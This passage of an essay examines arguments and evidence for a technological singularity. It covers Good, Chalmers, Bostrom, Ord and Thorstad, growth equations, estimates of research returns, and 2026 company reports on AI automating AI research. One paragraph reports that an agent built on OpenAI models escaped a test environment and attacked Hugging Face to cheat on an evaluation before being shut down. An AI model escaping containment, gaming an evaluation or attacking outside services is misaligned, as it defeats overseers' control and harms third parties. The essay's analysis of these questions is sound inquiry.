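He then fitted the model to the data before a given date and compared its predictions with what happened next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was much higher than predicted, so the model did not predict the Industrial Revolution. All four output figures since 1990 were lower than predicted, because recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model implies. The long fit is also not fully independent of von Foerster's, because most people before 1800 lived near subsistence, and estimates of early output are largely population estimates multiplied by about $400 a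 head.

Roodman does not treat 2047 as a literal forecast, since output cannot be infinite. In his technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), adding natural resources to the model removes the infinities, and explosive growth can then turn into collapse. He concludes that the world economy tends towards instability over the long run. That is a good reason not to assume that growth will stay at a few per cent a year for ever, but it does not support any particular date for an explosion.

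### Did the Singularity arrive in 2026?

Earlier forecasters of superintelligence were mostly too optimistic. In 1965 I. J. Good thought people would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected human-level intelligence in supercomputers by 2010, and ten years later he moved the date to 2040. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away.

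Some technology leaders say the singularity has begun. In January 2026 Elon Musk wrote that "2026 is the year of Singularity", as Fair Observer reports. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, spoke in May of standing in its "foothills", and in July OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed such talk as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. The American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the word.

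Altman made the remark after an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the analyst Brian Jackson, who thinks a Singularity would also require an AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. The escaped agent was pursuing a task that people had given it, and OpenAI was able to shut it down.

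Whether the Singularity has come depends largely on whose meaning one uses:

| What "Singularity" means | Had it happened by late 2026? |
|---|---|
| People merge with machines and multiply their intelligence (Kurzweil) | No |
| Minds greater than human ones exist (Vinge) | Not generally, though AI surpasses people at many tasks |
| Machines design better machines with little human help (Good) | Only in part |
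| Economic growth accelerates without limit (Nordhaus) | No |
| AI gradually transforms the world as its abilities grow (Altman) | Yes, it is under way |
| Technology develops beyond human control (Marcus) | No, in his view, because people can still switch it off |

Much of the dispute is therefore about words. Axios reports that AI does a growing share of AI research, while people still choose the goals, check the results and run the computers. Hassabis and Marcus could both accept that description, with Hassabis calling it the foothills and Marcus saying that nothing has arrived.

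Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), deny that current systems can learn as they go or make themselves smarter. They also reject the idea that intelligence is a single scale on which machines are overtaking people, since AI far exceeds humans at some tasks and fails at others that a child can do. Uneven abilities can still have enormous effects if AI does most of AI research well.

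Bostrom compares the Singularity to falling into a black hole, where a traveller crosses the point of no return without noticing. He may be right, but then nobody could check whether the Singularity had happened. Altman made more specific forecasts in his 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", quoted in Fortune (2025). He wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems that can work out new insights, and that 2027 might bring robots able to do tasks in the real world. The mathematical results of 2026 bear out his forecast about insights, though a machine that can prove a new theorem may still be unable to design its own successor.

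## The argument from self-improving machines

Kurzweil and Roodman extended past trends into the future. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) instead based his case for an intelligence explosion on what a machine could do once it far surpassed people at every intellectual task, including the design of better machines. He called such a machine "ultraintelligent" and concluded that the first one would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

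*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) connects part of the idea with earlier work by John von Neumann, who began to ask in the late 1940s how a machine could reproduce itself. He thought that machines below a critical size could build only machines simpler than themselves, while each machine above it could build a more complex one, and the process could become "explosive".

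Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and today's leading AI models are neural networks. He also suggested that anyone who could build a machine of human intelligence could make it ultraintelligent for about double the cost. But as Gizmodo points out, he wanted the machine to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often leave out this condition when they quote him.

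By Good's definition, the machine surpasses people at every intellectual task, so it must be better than they are at designing machines. The definition does not settle how much better its successor would be, or how long the design would take. If each machine improved only slightly on the last, or took fifty years to design the next, the result would not be an explosion.

### Chalmers's three premises

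The philosopher David Chalmers, who also defended the consciousness of uploads, tried to make the argument precise enough for critics to see exactly which step they reject. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses that word for Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite. He defines "AI" as artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's, and "AI+" as intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

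1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise also assumes no "defeaters", by which he means anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings. Examples include a nuclear war, a ban on research and a lack of interest.

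Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it much faster. A critic could answer that the brain is not wholly mechanical, or that evolution needed enormous luck. In 2010, Chalmers thought nobody was close to finding the right algorithms and said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years. The premise is much easier to accept now.

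The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers points out that parents already create human-level intelligence by having children, but they cannot get geniuses by doing it more skilfully. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because a more exact copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. He therefore needs what he calls an extendible method, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning was one of his examples, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. They reached today's AI by machine learning and are still improving it, which supports the premise. A critic would have to say that the method will stop working at about the human level, and it would be a strange coincidence if the limit lay there.

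### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers's third premise contains Good's explosion, in which each machine designs a better one until there is superintelligence.

But the steps might get smaller. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10 per cent gain in intelligence allows a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine in this series is cleverer than its maker, as Good's argument requires, yet the series would never rise more than about 21 per cent above the starting point, however long it continued. If every generation instead gained 10 per cent, the 49th would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the humans who started the series.

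Chalmers rules out the shrinking series by relying on the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He calls it the most crucial assumption in the argument. It only has to hold for one kind of system that people could build, and only until superintelligence arrives.

Chalmers offers little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He suggests that a 10 per cent gain in ability would probably lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, and compares the mathematician Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. One of Thorstad's objections is that this is a single observation from a time when easy discoveries were still available. Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries two years after the article appeared, and was mildly disappointed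 that none had focused on the thesis.

The argument also works if a narrower ability, such as programming, replaces intelligence. Other abilities would then explode only if they improved along with it. Chalmers finds this more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy, though he adds that very good designers might be able to create happy beings. This matters to transhumanists because an explosion of programming skill would not carry out Pearce's plan to abolish suffering unless somebody chose to use it for that.

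Chalmers thinks that if anything prevents an intelligence explosion, it will probably be a decision not to create more intelligent machines. He doubts that a ban could last indefinitely. When he discussed the idea with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would not try to prevent AI, because a foreign power might then build it first.

### From Bostrom's formula to a growth equation

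In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom put the question of speed into a formula:

*rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance*

*Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, describes optimisation power as the effort people or machines apply to making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance as how hard that is. Bostrom also weights the effort by its quality. Recalcitrance can fall as well as rise, as in a jigsaw, where the corners and edges are easy, the middle is hard, and the last few pieces go quickly again.

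At first, human engineers supply nearly all the optimisation power. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point at which the system itself begins to supply most of it. After that, each gain in intelligence also increases the optimisation power applied to the next. He thought recalcitrance might be low around the same time, for example if a single missing insight had been holding AI back. He therefore expected the rise from human level to superintelligence to take anything from minutes to years, and thought decades unlikely. In one of his examples, as Thorstad reports, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and reaches infinity after eighteen months.

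The formula yields a prediction only once someone specifies how optimisation power and recalcitrance change as the machine improves. Suppose the machine does all the research, so that optimisation power is proportional to its capability, *A*. The rate of improvement is then proportional to *A* if recalcitrance stays constant, to √*A* if recalcitrance rises in proportion to √*A*, and to *A*√*A* if recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to √*A*.

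All three are cases of *dA/dt* = *kA^p*, the equation behind the failed population forecast. In the three cases just described, the growth exponent *p* is 1, 0.5 and 1.5. The table shows what happens if *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.7 a year:

| Years | *A* if *p* = 0.5 | *A* if *p* = 1 | *A* if *p* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 11 |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 64 |
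| 2.8 | 3.9 | 7.1 | 2,500 |
| 2.9 | 4.1 | 7.6 | Already infinite |

After one year, an observer with slightly inaccurate measurements could hardly tell the three apart. Eighteen months later, the machine in the last column is more than ten times as capable as either of the others.

A small change in *p* has such a large effect because the exponent applies to *A*, and *A* keeps growing. All three machines start by improving at 70 per cent a year. At a capability of 64, the machine with *p* = 1 is still improving at that rate, the one with *p* = 0.5 has slowed to 9 per cent, and the one with *p* = 1.5 has sped up to 560 per cent. With *p* = 1, every doubling takes about a year. With *p* = 0.5, each doubling takes 41 per cent longer than the last. With *p* = 1.5, each takes 29 per cent less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings would take less than three years in total.

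Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, give a general formula for the date. When *A* starts at 1 and *p* is above 1, growth at this rate reaches infinity after 1 ÷ (*k*(*p* − 1)) years. In the example, that is 1 ÷ (0.7 × 0.5), or about 2.9 years. It would take about 14 years if *p* were 1.1, and about 143 if *p* were 1.01. If *p* is 1 or less, growth never reaches infinity, as long as *k* stays below some fixed limit.

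### Where the exponent comes from

Economists have a model of research that breaks *p* down into parts that people can try to measure. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper published in August 2026, traces it to the American economist Charles Jones. In 1995 Jones proposed that technology *A* improves at the rate

*dA/dt* = *c* × *L^λ* × *A^(1 − β)*

where *L* is the number of researchers and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is the payoff to adding researchers. It is at most 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and have to co-ordinate. The exponent β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. With a fixed number of human researchers and any β above zero, technology grows more slowly than an exponential. Jones thought it had kept growing exponentially because the population, and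 with it the number of researchers, had grown too.

If AI does the research, better technology directly produces more researchers. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI programs and *C* the amount of computing power. When programs become twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many of them, so the number of artificial researchers is *L* = *CA*. Substituting *CA* for *L* in Jones's equation raises *A* to the power 1 + λ − β, which equals *p* when computing power is fixed.

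Growth is faster than exponential only if λ is greater than β. Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.6. When *A* doubles, the doubled workforce makes research about 52 per cent faster. If β is 0.4, the greater difficulty of finding ideas reduces that gain, so the percentage growth rate rises by 15 per cent and *p* is 1.2. If β is 0.8, the difficulty outweighs the extra workers, so the growth rate falls by 13 per cent and *p* is 0.8. Economists often express the same condition as a ratio, λ ÷ β, which they call *r*, the returns to research effort. *r* is above 1 exactly when *p* is above 1.

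Ord notes that this models a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion, since the computers run more and more researchers who are no cleverer than before. The model could therefore be too cautious, because the artificial researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent. It also holds computing power fixed, so it leaves out any speed-up from building more chips.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

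If *p* is above 1, the graph of capability has a vertical asymptote, which means that capability grows without limit as a finite date approaches. Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without having such an asymptote. Many writers on AI have treated the two as the same thing, a mistake that Ord shows comes from assuming that the rate of improvement must be a power of *A*.

Suppose instead that the rate is proportional to *A* log *A*. For a suitable *k*, capability that started at 2 would square itself every year, reaching 4 after one year, 16 after two, 256 after three, 65,536 after four and more than 4 billion after five. This growth eventually overtakes every exponential, but *A* is still finite on every date.

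Growth has an asymptote if capability would take a finite time to rise from its starting level to infinity. Ord calculates this time by adding up the time needed for each small gain, which is the size of the gain divided by the current rate of growth. If the rate is proportional to *A*^1.5, growth speeds up quickly enough for the total to be finite. If it is proportional to *A* log *A*, each further gain still takes less time than the one before, but the total is infinite.

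Growth of this kind could occur if *A* were the number of artificial researchers and each became slightly more productive as the total grew, because they could use one another's results. Kurzweil preferred the same formula in a discussion with Vinge and Moravec in 2003. Although many people associate him with a technological singularity, he thought a mathematical one unlikely, since it was hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord admits that this kind of equation leaves only a very narrow range between exponential growth and an asymptote. Almost any duplication of work or shortage of ideas would push growth out of that range.

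### The time it takes to go round the loop

Ord's more important result comes from treating improvement as a series of steps. In an equation such as *dA/dt* = *kA^p*, every tiny gain in capability instantly speeds up the next. In practice, engineers have to design a new model, train it and put it to work before it can help them develop its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

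If the generation time is fixed, capability cannot reach infinity on any date, because only a finite number of loops can finish before then and each adds a finite amount. If gains in the earlier example with *p* = 1.5 take effect only every six months, capability after two and a half years is about 8 instead of 64. It remains finite on the date when the original example reached infinity, and it is about 4,900 after five years. Growth is still faster than any exponential.

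An asymptote requires the generation time to shrink quickly towards zero. The American computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose that artificial researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take only four years in total. Chalmers adds that if each generation were also 10 per cent more intelligent, intelligence would become infinite within the same four years.

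If the loops shorten too slowly, there is no asymptote, however fast capability grows in each loop. For example, if they took one year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, about 12,000 of them would fit into the first ten years, but their total length would have no limit. If they shortened only slightly faster, there would be an asymptote, even if the gain in each loop got smaller, provided that the gains still added up without limit. Ord proves that an asymptote occurs exactly when the loops' total length is finite and their total gain is unlimited.

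Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the generation time could get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite its surrounding software, such as its tools and instructions, in seconds, but these changes will probably soon stop helping if the model itself stays the same. Better ways of training models take months to develop, and new ways of manufacturing chips can take decades. Machines might shorten these periods considerably, but some minimum would probably remain.

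If each loop improved capability by the same percentage, an explosion would have four phases. AI would first improve exponentially at the pace of human researchers. As machines took over more of the work, the loops would get shorter and growth would be faster than exponential. Once the loops were as short as possible, growth would be exponential again, but much faster than in the first phase. Finally, it would level off as the machines approached a limit, which could come from their hardware, their training data or the design of the first system. Ord points out that this limit might be far below the greatest intelligence possible.

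### What is left of the Singularity

Ord's analysis removes most of the reason to expect a Singularity in the strict mathematical sense, and it also means that rising growth rates alone are not a sign of one. If an AI's capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, a forecaster who assumed a power law would predict infinite capability at some date. Yet capability would always remain finite, even if the pattern continued for ever. No set of measurements over a limited period can prove that an asymptote lies ahead, because that depends on how capability grows after the last measurement.

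The choice of measure can also create an asymptote even when nothing dramatic happens. Suppose engineers track the average time between an AI's mistakes at some task. If the AI became perfectly reliable at that task, the average would go to infinity, though the AI might still lack many human abilities.

Hardly any believers in an intelligence explosion expect infinite intelligence, so limits on growth weaken their case less than it might seem. Chalmers accepted that physical laws would stop growth somewhere. His argument needs only a large enough increase, and 49 successive gains of 10 per cent would multiply intelligence by more than a hundred. Those 49 generations would take about 25 years at six months each, about four years at one month each, and less than a year at one week each. None of these cases involves an asymptote, but a society would have far more time to react in the first than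 in the last.

Progress can be dangerous even if it is no faster than exponential. Ord imagines AI making research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve. Each year would then bring a decade of progress at the human pace, and safety research and public debate might not speed up to match. A company a few months ahead of its rivals would also have a much larger lead in capability. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

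## Objections to runaway growth, and the evidence so far

Machines that improve machines will cause an intelligence explosion only if they speed up research more than its growing difficulty slows it down. Thorstad doubts that they will. He is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, but he objects to the claim that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was hundreds or thousands of times greater than ours.

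### Thorstad's five objections

Thorstad begins with the burden of proof. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years. Many believers in an intelligence explosion expect growth on that scale within months or a few years. Thorstad thinks such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence, and that showing the growth is physically possible is not enough. This is fair, but the burden depends on the claim. Someone who expects AI to make research ten times faster for a while needs much less evidence than Bostrom, who gives an example in which intelligence reaches infinity after eighteen months.

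Thorstad also argues that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people first catch the easily fooled fish near the surface. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars that companies spent on research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Chip designers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years or so, but by 2014 this took eighteen times as much research as it had in 1971. Thorstad thinks artificial researchers would have the same trouble, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them.

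A single slow step can also limit the speed of a whole process. If engineers make nine tenths of a program's work instantaneous but cannot speed up the rest, the program runs only ten times faster. Better AI hardware depends on mining, factories and power stations, and nobody could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight.

Hardware has limits too. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they use too much power, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Engineers may find ways around these limits, but Thorstad expects growth to slow while they look.

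Finally, he argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues, which covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential increases in computing power brought only steady gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, from 3,500 to 114 billion, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

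This objection depends heavily on the scale used to measure performance. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 400 points gives a player odds of about ten to one, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Steady gains in rating are therefore exponential gains in the odds of winning. Thorstad wrote in 2024 that nobody had offered a plausible measure on which performance consistently grew exponentially. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has since published one, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take human experts. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length at first doubled about every seven months, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Thorstad could reply that companies achieved this by using exponentially more computing power, which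 they may not be able to keep doing.

### His case against Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that this is a single early case. He also points out that intelligence and design ability are different, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers could restate the argument in terms of design ability alone, but it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

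Bostrom gave five reasons to expect low recalcitrance, his term for how hard it is to make a system more intelligent. Thorstad finds three of them plausible but weak, because the gains they describe might soon run out. Engineers could probably improve the first brain emulation quickly, for example by simplifying the model of its neurons. They could also train an AI on more text, such as the whole Library of Congress, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad points out that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and "this knowledge has only taken us so far". Bostrom's other two reasons are that one clever insight might produce superintelligence, and that an AI might improve rapidly once its general reasoning was good enough to work on itself. Thorstad thinks these merely restate the hope of an intelligence explosion.

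To get infinite growth, Bostrom also assumed that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence. He supported this by supposing that a system's capacity had doubled every eighteen months under constant effort, roughly in line with the history of computing. Thorstad answers that effort was not constant, because chip research grew eighteen-fold, and concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

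Thorstad's figures are right, but they do not prove his conclusion on their own. The effort needed to *double* the number of transistors rose eighteen-fold, but Bostrom's formula uses the effort needed for each *additional* unit of capability. By 2014 each doubling added millions of times as many transistors as in 1971, so the effort per additional transistor had fallen enormously. Thorstad's objection therefore depends on his other claim, that intelligence grows far more slowly than transistor counts.

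### How growth can accelerate while ideas get harder to find

Diminishing returns do not rule out an explosion if better AI also means more researchers. As in Ord's growth equation, progress then accelerates when λ, the payoff to adding researchers, is greater than β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. In that case, the ratio *r* = λ/β and the growth exponent *p* are both above 1.

*r* measures how many times a technology's efficiency doubles, over the long run, for each doubling of research effort. If programs become twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many artificial researchers. If *r* is 2, this larger workforce can eventually make programs four times as efficient, and progress speeds up. If *r* is 0.5, it can make them only 41 per cent more efficient, so each improvement is smaller than the last and progress slows down.

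In Thorstad's own example of diminishing returns, *r* is about 5, well above 1. Chip research increased eighteen-fold over 43 years, which is just over four doublings, while transistor counts doubled more than twenty times. Each doubling of research therefore went with about five doublings of transistors. If chips had been able to do the research themselves, and twice as many transistors had meant twice as much research, progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find.

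The transistor example shows that a fall in research productivity, however large, can't settle the question unless we also know how much the technology improved over the same period. It doesn't show that AI will have runaway growth, because transistors are not intelligence, the eighteen-fold figure includes spending on equipment as well as researchers, and other fields have much lower returns.

### A weaker thesis

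In a reply to Thorstad and other critics, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, distinguish a weak form of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. Both predict rapid progress once AI can contribute to AI research, but only the strong form requires the sustained, accelerating growth that Thorstad disputes. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson think the weak form is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. They also defend the strong form, using data on machine learning and a growth model that allows for diminishing returns.

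In the abstract of the talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, Kirk-Giannini calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could change what AI can do within a short time, in ways that matter for safety.

In an October 2025 interview for Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad said that people who defend a "weak" singularity hypothesis are making "an entirely different claim". He pointed to a 2012 essay collection whose editors had defined a singularity by accelerating growth and a break in human history, and accused the hypothesis's defenders of using the word "weak" to back away from what they had said.

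He is right about the usual meaning, and establishing the weak thesis would not prove Good or Bostrom right. But governments deciding whether to prepare for very fast progress need to know whether it is coming, whatever people call it. The difference matters more to people who hope that superintelligence will soon cure ageing or upload everybody, because the weak thesis does not imply that machines will be powerful enough to do so. The weak thesis also gives less support to the fear that a single AI project could take over the world before others caught up.

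### Are copies of one AI separate researchers?

Growth models usually assume that doubling the number of running copies of an AI is equivalent to doubling the number of researchers. One reader of a draft by Kirk-Giannini and Davidson objected that a chatbot's answers do not become twice as good when it has twice as long to think. A newly hired scientist also brings different training and ideas, whereas every copy of an AI starts with the same blind spots.

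Kirk-Giannini replied that the copies would work on different problems in parallel rather than all trying to improve the same answer. If a machine could duplicate Ava, a brilliant engineer, her copies could retrain and develop new ideas, just as engineers do now. A company that hired more people instead would have to accept less and less talented ones, because the supply of brilliant engineers is limited. The reader accepted that a few Avas would be very useful, but thought that a company made up only of Avas would become a "groupthink factory".

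Both points can be true, and the result depends heavily on how much weight each deserves. Suppose that *r* would be 1.4 if every copy counted as a full researcher. If doubling the number of copies added only as much as hiring 62 per cent more researchers, *r* would fall to about 0.98, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating. On the other hand, a new model might be better than its predecessor as well as cheaper to run. Many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius, so gains in quality could matter more than they do in the growth models.

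The same reader pointed out that the draft gave the lower end of one range for *r* as 0.082 instead of 0.82, and Kirk-Giannini agreed to correct the misprint. They disagreed about *r* for linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under a set of constraints. The reader thought the central estimate in the draft's source was about 1.08, barely above the threshold, while Kirk-Giannini preferred a simpler calculation that gave 1.66.

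### What the estimates of *r* imply

Researchers usually estimate *r* by comparing how fast a technology has improved with how fast the effort to improve it has grown. In March 2025, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concluded that AI software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which implies an *r* above 1.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, drew its best data for *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* from Stockfish, a free chess program. Stockfish's developers estimate how much stronger each update makes the program and record how many tests they run on proposed changes. From these records, Epoch AI estimated *r* at 0.83. Its central estimates for four other areas of software were above 1, but it gave the chess result more weight because it had only an average rate of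 progress for each of the others.

Chan and colleagues rely on later work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models.

| Field | *r* | Main weakness of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The whole US economy | About 0.3 | Covers far more than software |
| The chess program Stockfish | 0.83 | One program, with a margin of error that reaches above 1 |
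| Three areas of AI research | 1.2 to 1.9 | Uses the number of people publishing papers to measure research effort |
| Transistors on a chip | About 5 | Counts money as well as people |

The AI estimates are very uncertain. In two of the three areas, the range that Ho and Whitfill considered 90 per cent likely to contain the true value of *r* extends well below 1. For language models it runs from 1.07 to 3.21. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may also have come from the computing power that companies were rapidly adding during the years studied, which would make the estimates too high. Leaving out improvements made after a model's initial training would make them too low.

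Chan and colleagues calculate how fast progress would become if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back. Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the growth rate rises tenfold after 8.5 doublings, or about 17 months. At that rate, five weeks would bring as much progress as a year does today.

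This date depends on λ as well as *r*. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of research, which is hard to believe if researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic, and trust the ratio of λ to β more than either number. If λ were 0.6 and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years instead of 17 months.

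The length of the first doubling is also uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers cut the computing needed to train a model as good as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is one doubling of efficiency every nine months. With a λ of 0.6 and a first doubling of nine months, the speed-up would take about six years.

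### Whether computing power would hold AI back

A company with artificial researchers would not be short of labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers produce about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 to do one researcher's work for a day. If AI were as good as the best human researchers and cost no more to run than it does today, those tokens would be enough to do the work of 20 million researchers. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, but even 2 million would be far more than the thousands who work at the leading companies now.

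Those artificial researchers would also need computers for their experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for about two thirds of the research input at a leading AI company. On a standard economic assumption, extra thinking without extra computers would have only a third of the effect, which would reduce their estimates of *r* to between 0.4 and 0.6. These are below 1, so software progress would slow unless the supply of computers kept growing.

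If researchers have to test each idea at nearly the size of the largest models, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion. They may be able to keep improving software without many more computers if they can predict from small models how an idea will work in large ones. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed.

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson discusses a formula in which computing power and researchers' thinking can only partly replace each other. With one common choice of numbers, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. This limit rules out infinite growth, but at that speed a year's progress at the present rate would take about twelve days. Thorstad is probably right that bottlenecks would eventually stop an explosion, but they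 might not do so before it had changed a great deal.

Other shortages could arrive sooner. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that, after 2028, the supply of new text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. Models can learn from the success or failure of their own attempts in mathematics and programming, but in biology they may have to wait for laboratory experiments. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, one of the delays that Ord thought would keep growth finite.

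### What the companies report

*When AI builds itself*, published by the AI company Anthropic and cited by Chan and colleagues, reports that AI's share of the code the company approved rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a newsletter article, each person now produces eight times as much code. These figures measure code output, which can grow faster than the number of discoveries a company makes.

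Another of Anthropic's figures, closer to what an intelligence explosion requires, is the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. It rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. But Thorstad's point about slow steps applies. If AI did that 26 per cent instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 35 per cent faster.

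OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher (*Research acceleration*, 2026). In mid-August its researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since its records began in January 2025. But eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the company had also acquired much more computing power, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from AI agents. According to Fortune (2026), people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

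Google reports that it uses AI in almost all of its coding, technical design and search for research ideas, though to different degrees. Chan and colleagues, who quote this statement, also note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. None of this evidence measures how much faster the companies' models are improving because of their use of AI.

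METR (2026) notes that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any case in which AI helps to improve AI, and others only for growth that keeps accelerating or needs no human help. The first need not lead to runaway growth, because AI could contribute a great deal to each new model without making progress faster if the work was also getting harder.

### How close the feedback loop is to sustaining itself

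Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's measure of how capable AI models are, to estimate whether AI has begun to accelerate its own progress. They call the acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up even after companies stopped adding researchers and computers. They calculate that this would require each extra point on the index to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Since companies introduced coding agents, the gain has been about 9 per cent per point. Over ten points, productivity would rise by a factor of about 2.4 at the present rate, but it would have to quadruple for the acceleration to sustain itself.

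By this estimate, AI has not reached the threshold. Chan and colleagues agree, but add that the newest systems are probably getting close. Their estimates of *r* do not contradict this conclusion, because they describe what would happen if AI did *all* the research, while Cunningham and colleagues measure the help it gives now.

The 9 per cent figure is a rough calculation from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising. Two of them, writing for METR, describe their numbers as very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least sure how much a given improvement in AI speeds up the search for better algorithms, the step that Good and Chalmers took for granted.

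AI progress might also accelerate only in narrow areas. Machines could get very good at the measurable parts of AI research, such as making programs train faster, while improving more slowly at medicine, management or scientific judgement. The feedback loop inside AI companies would then be real, but its effect on everyone else would be much smaller.

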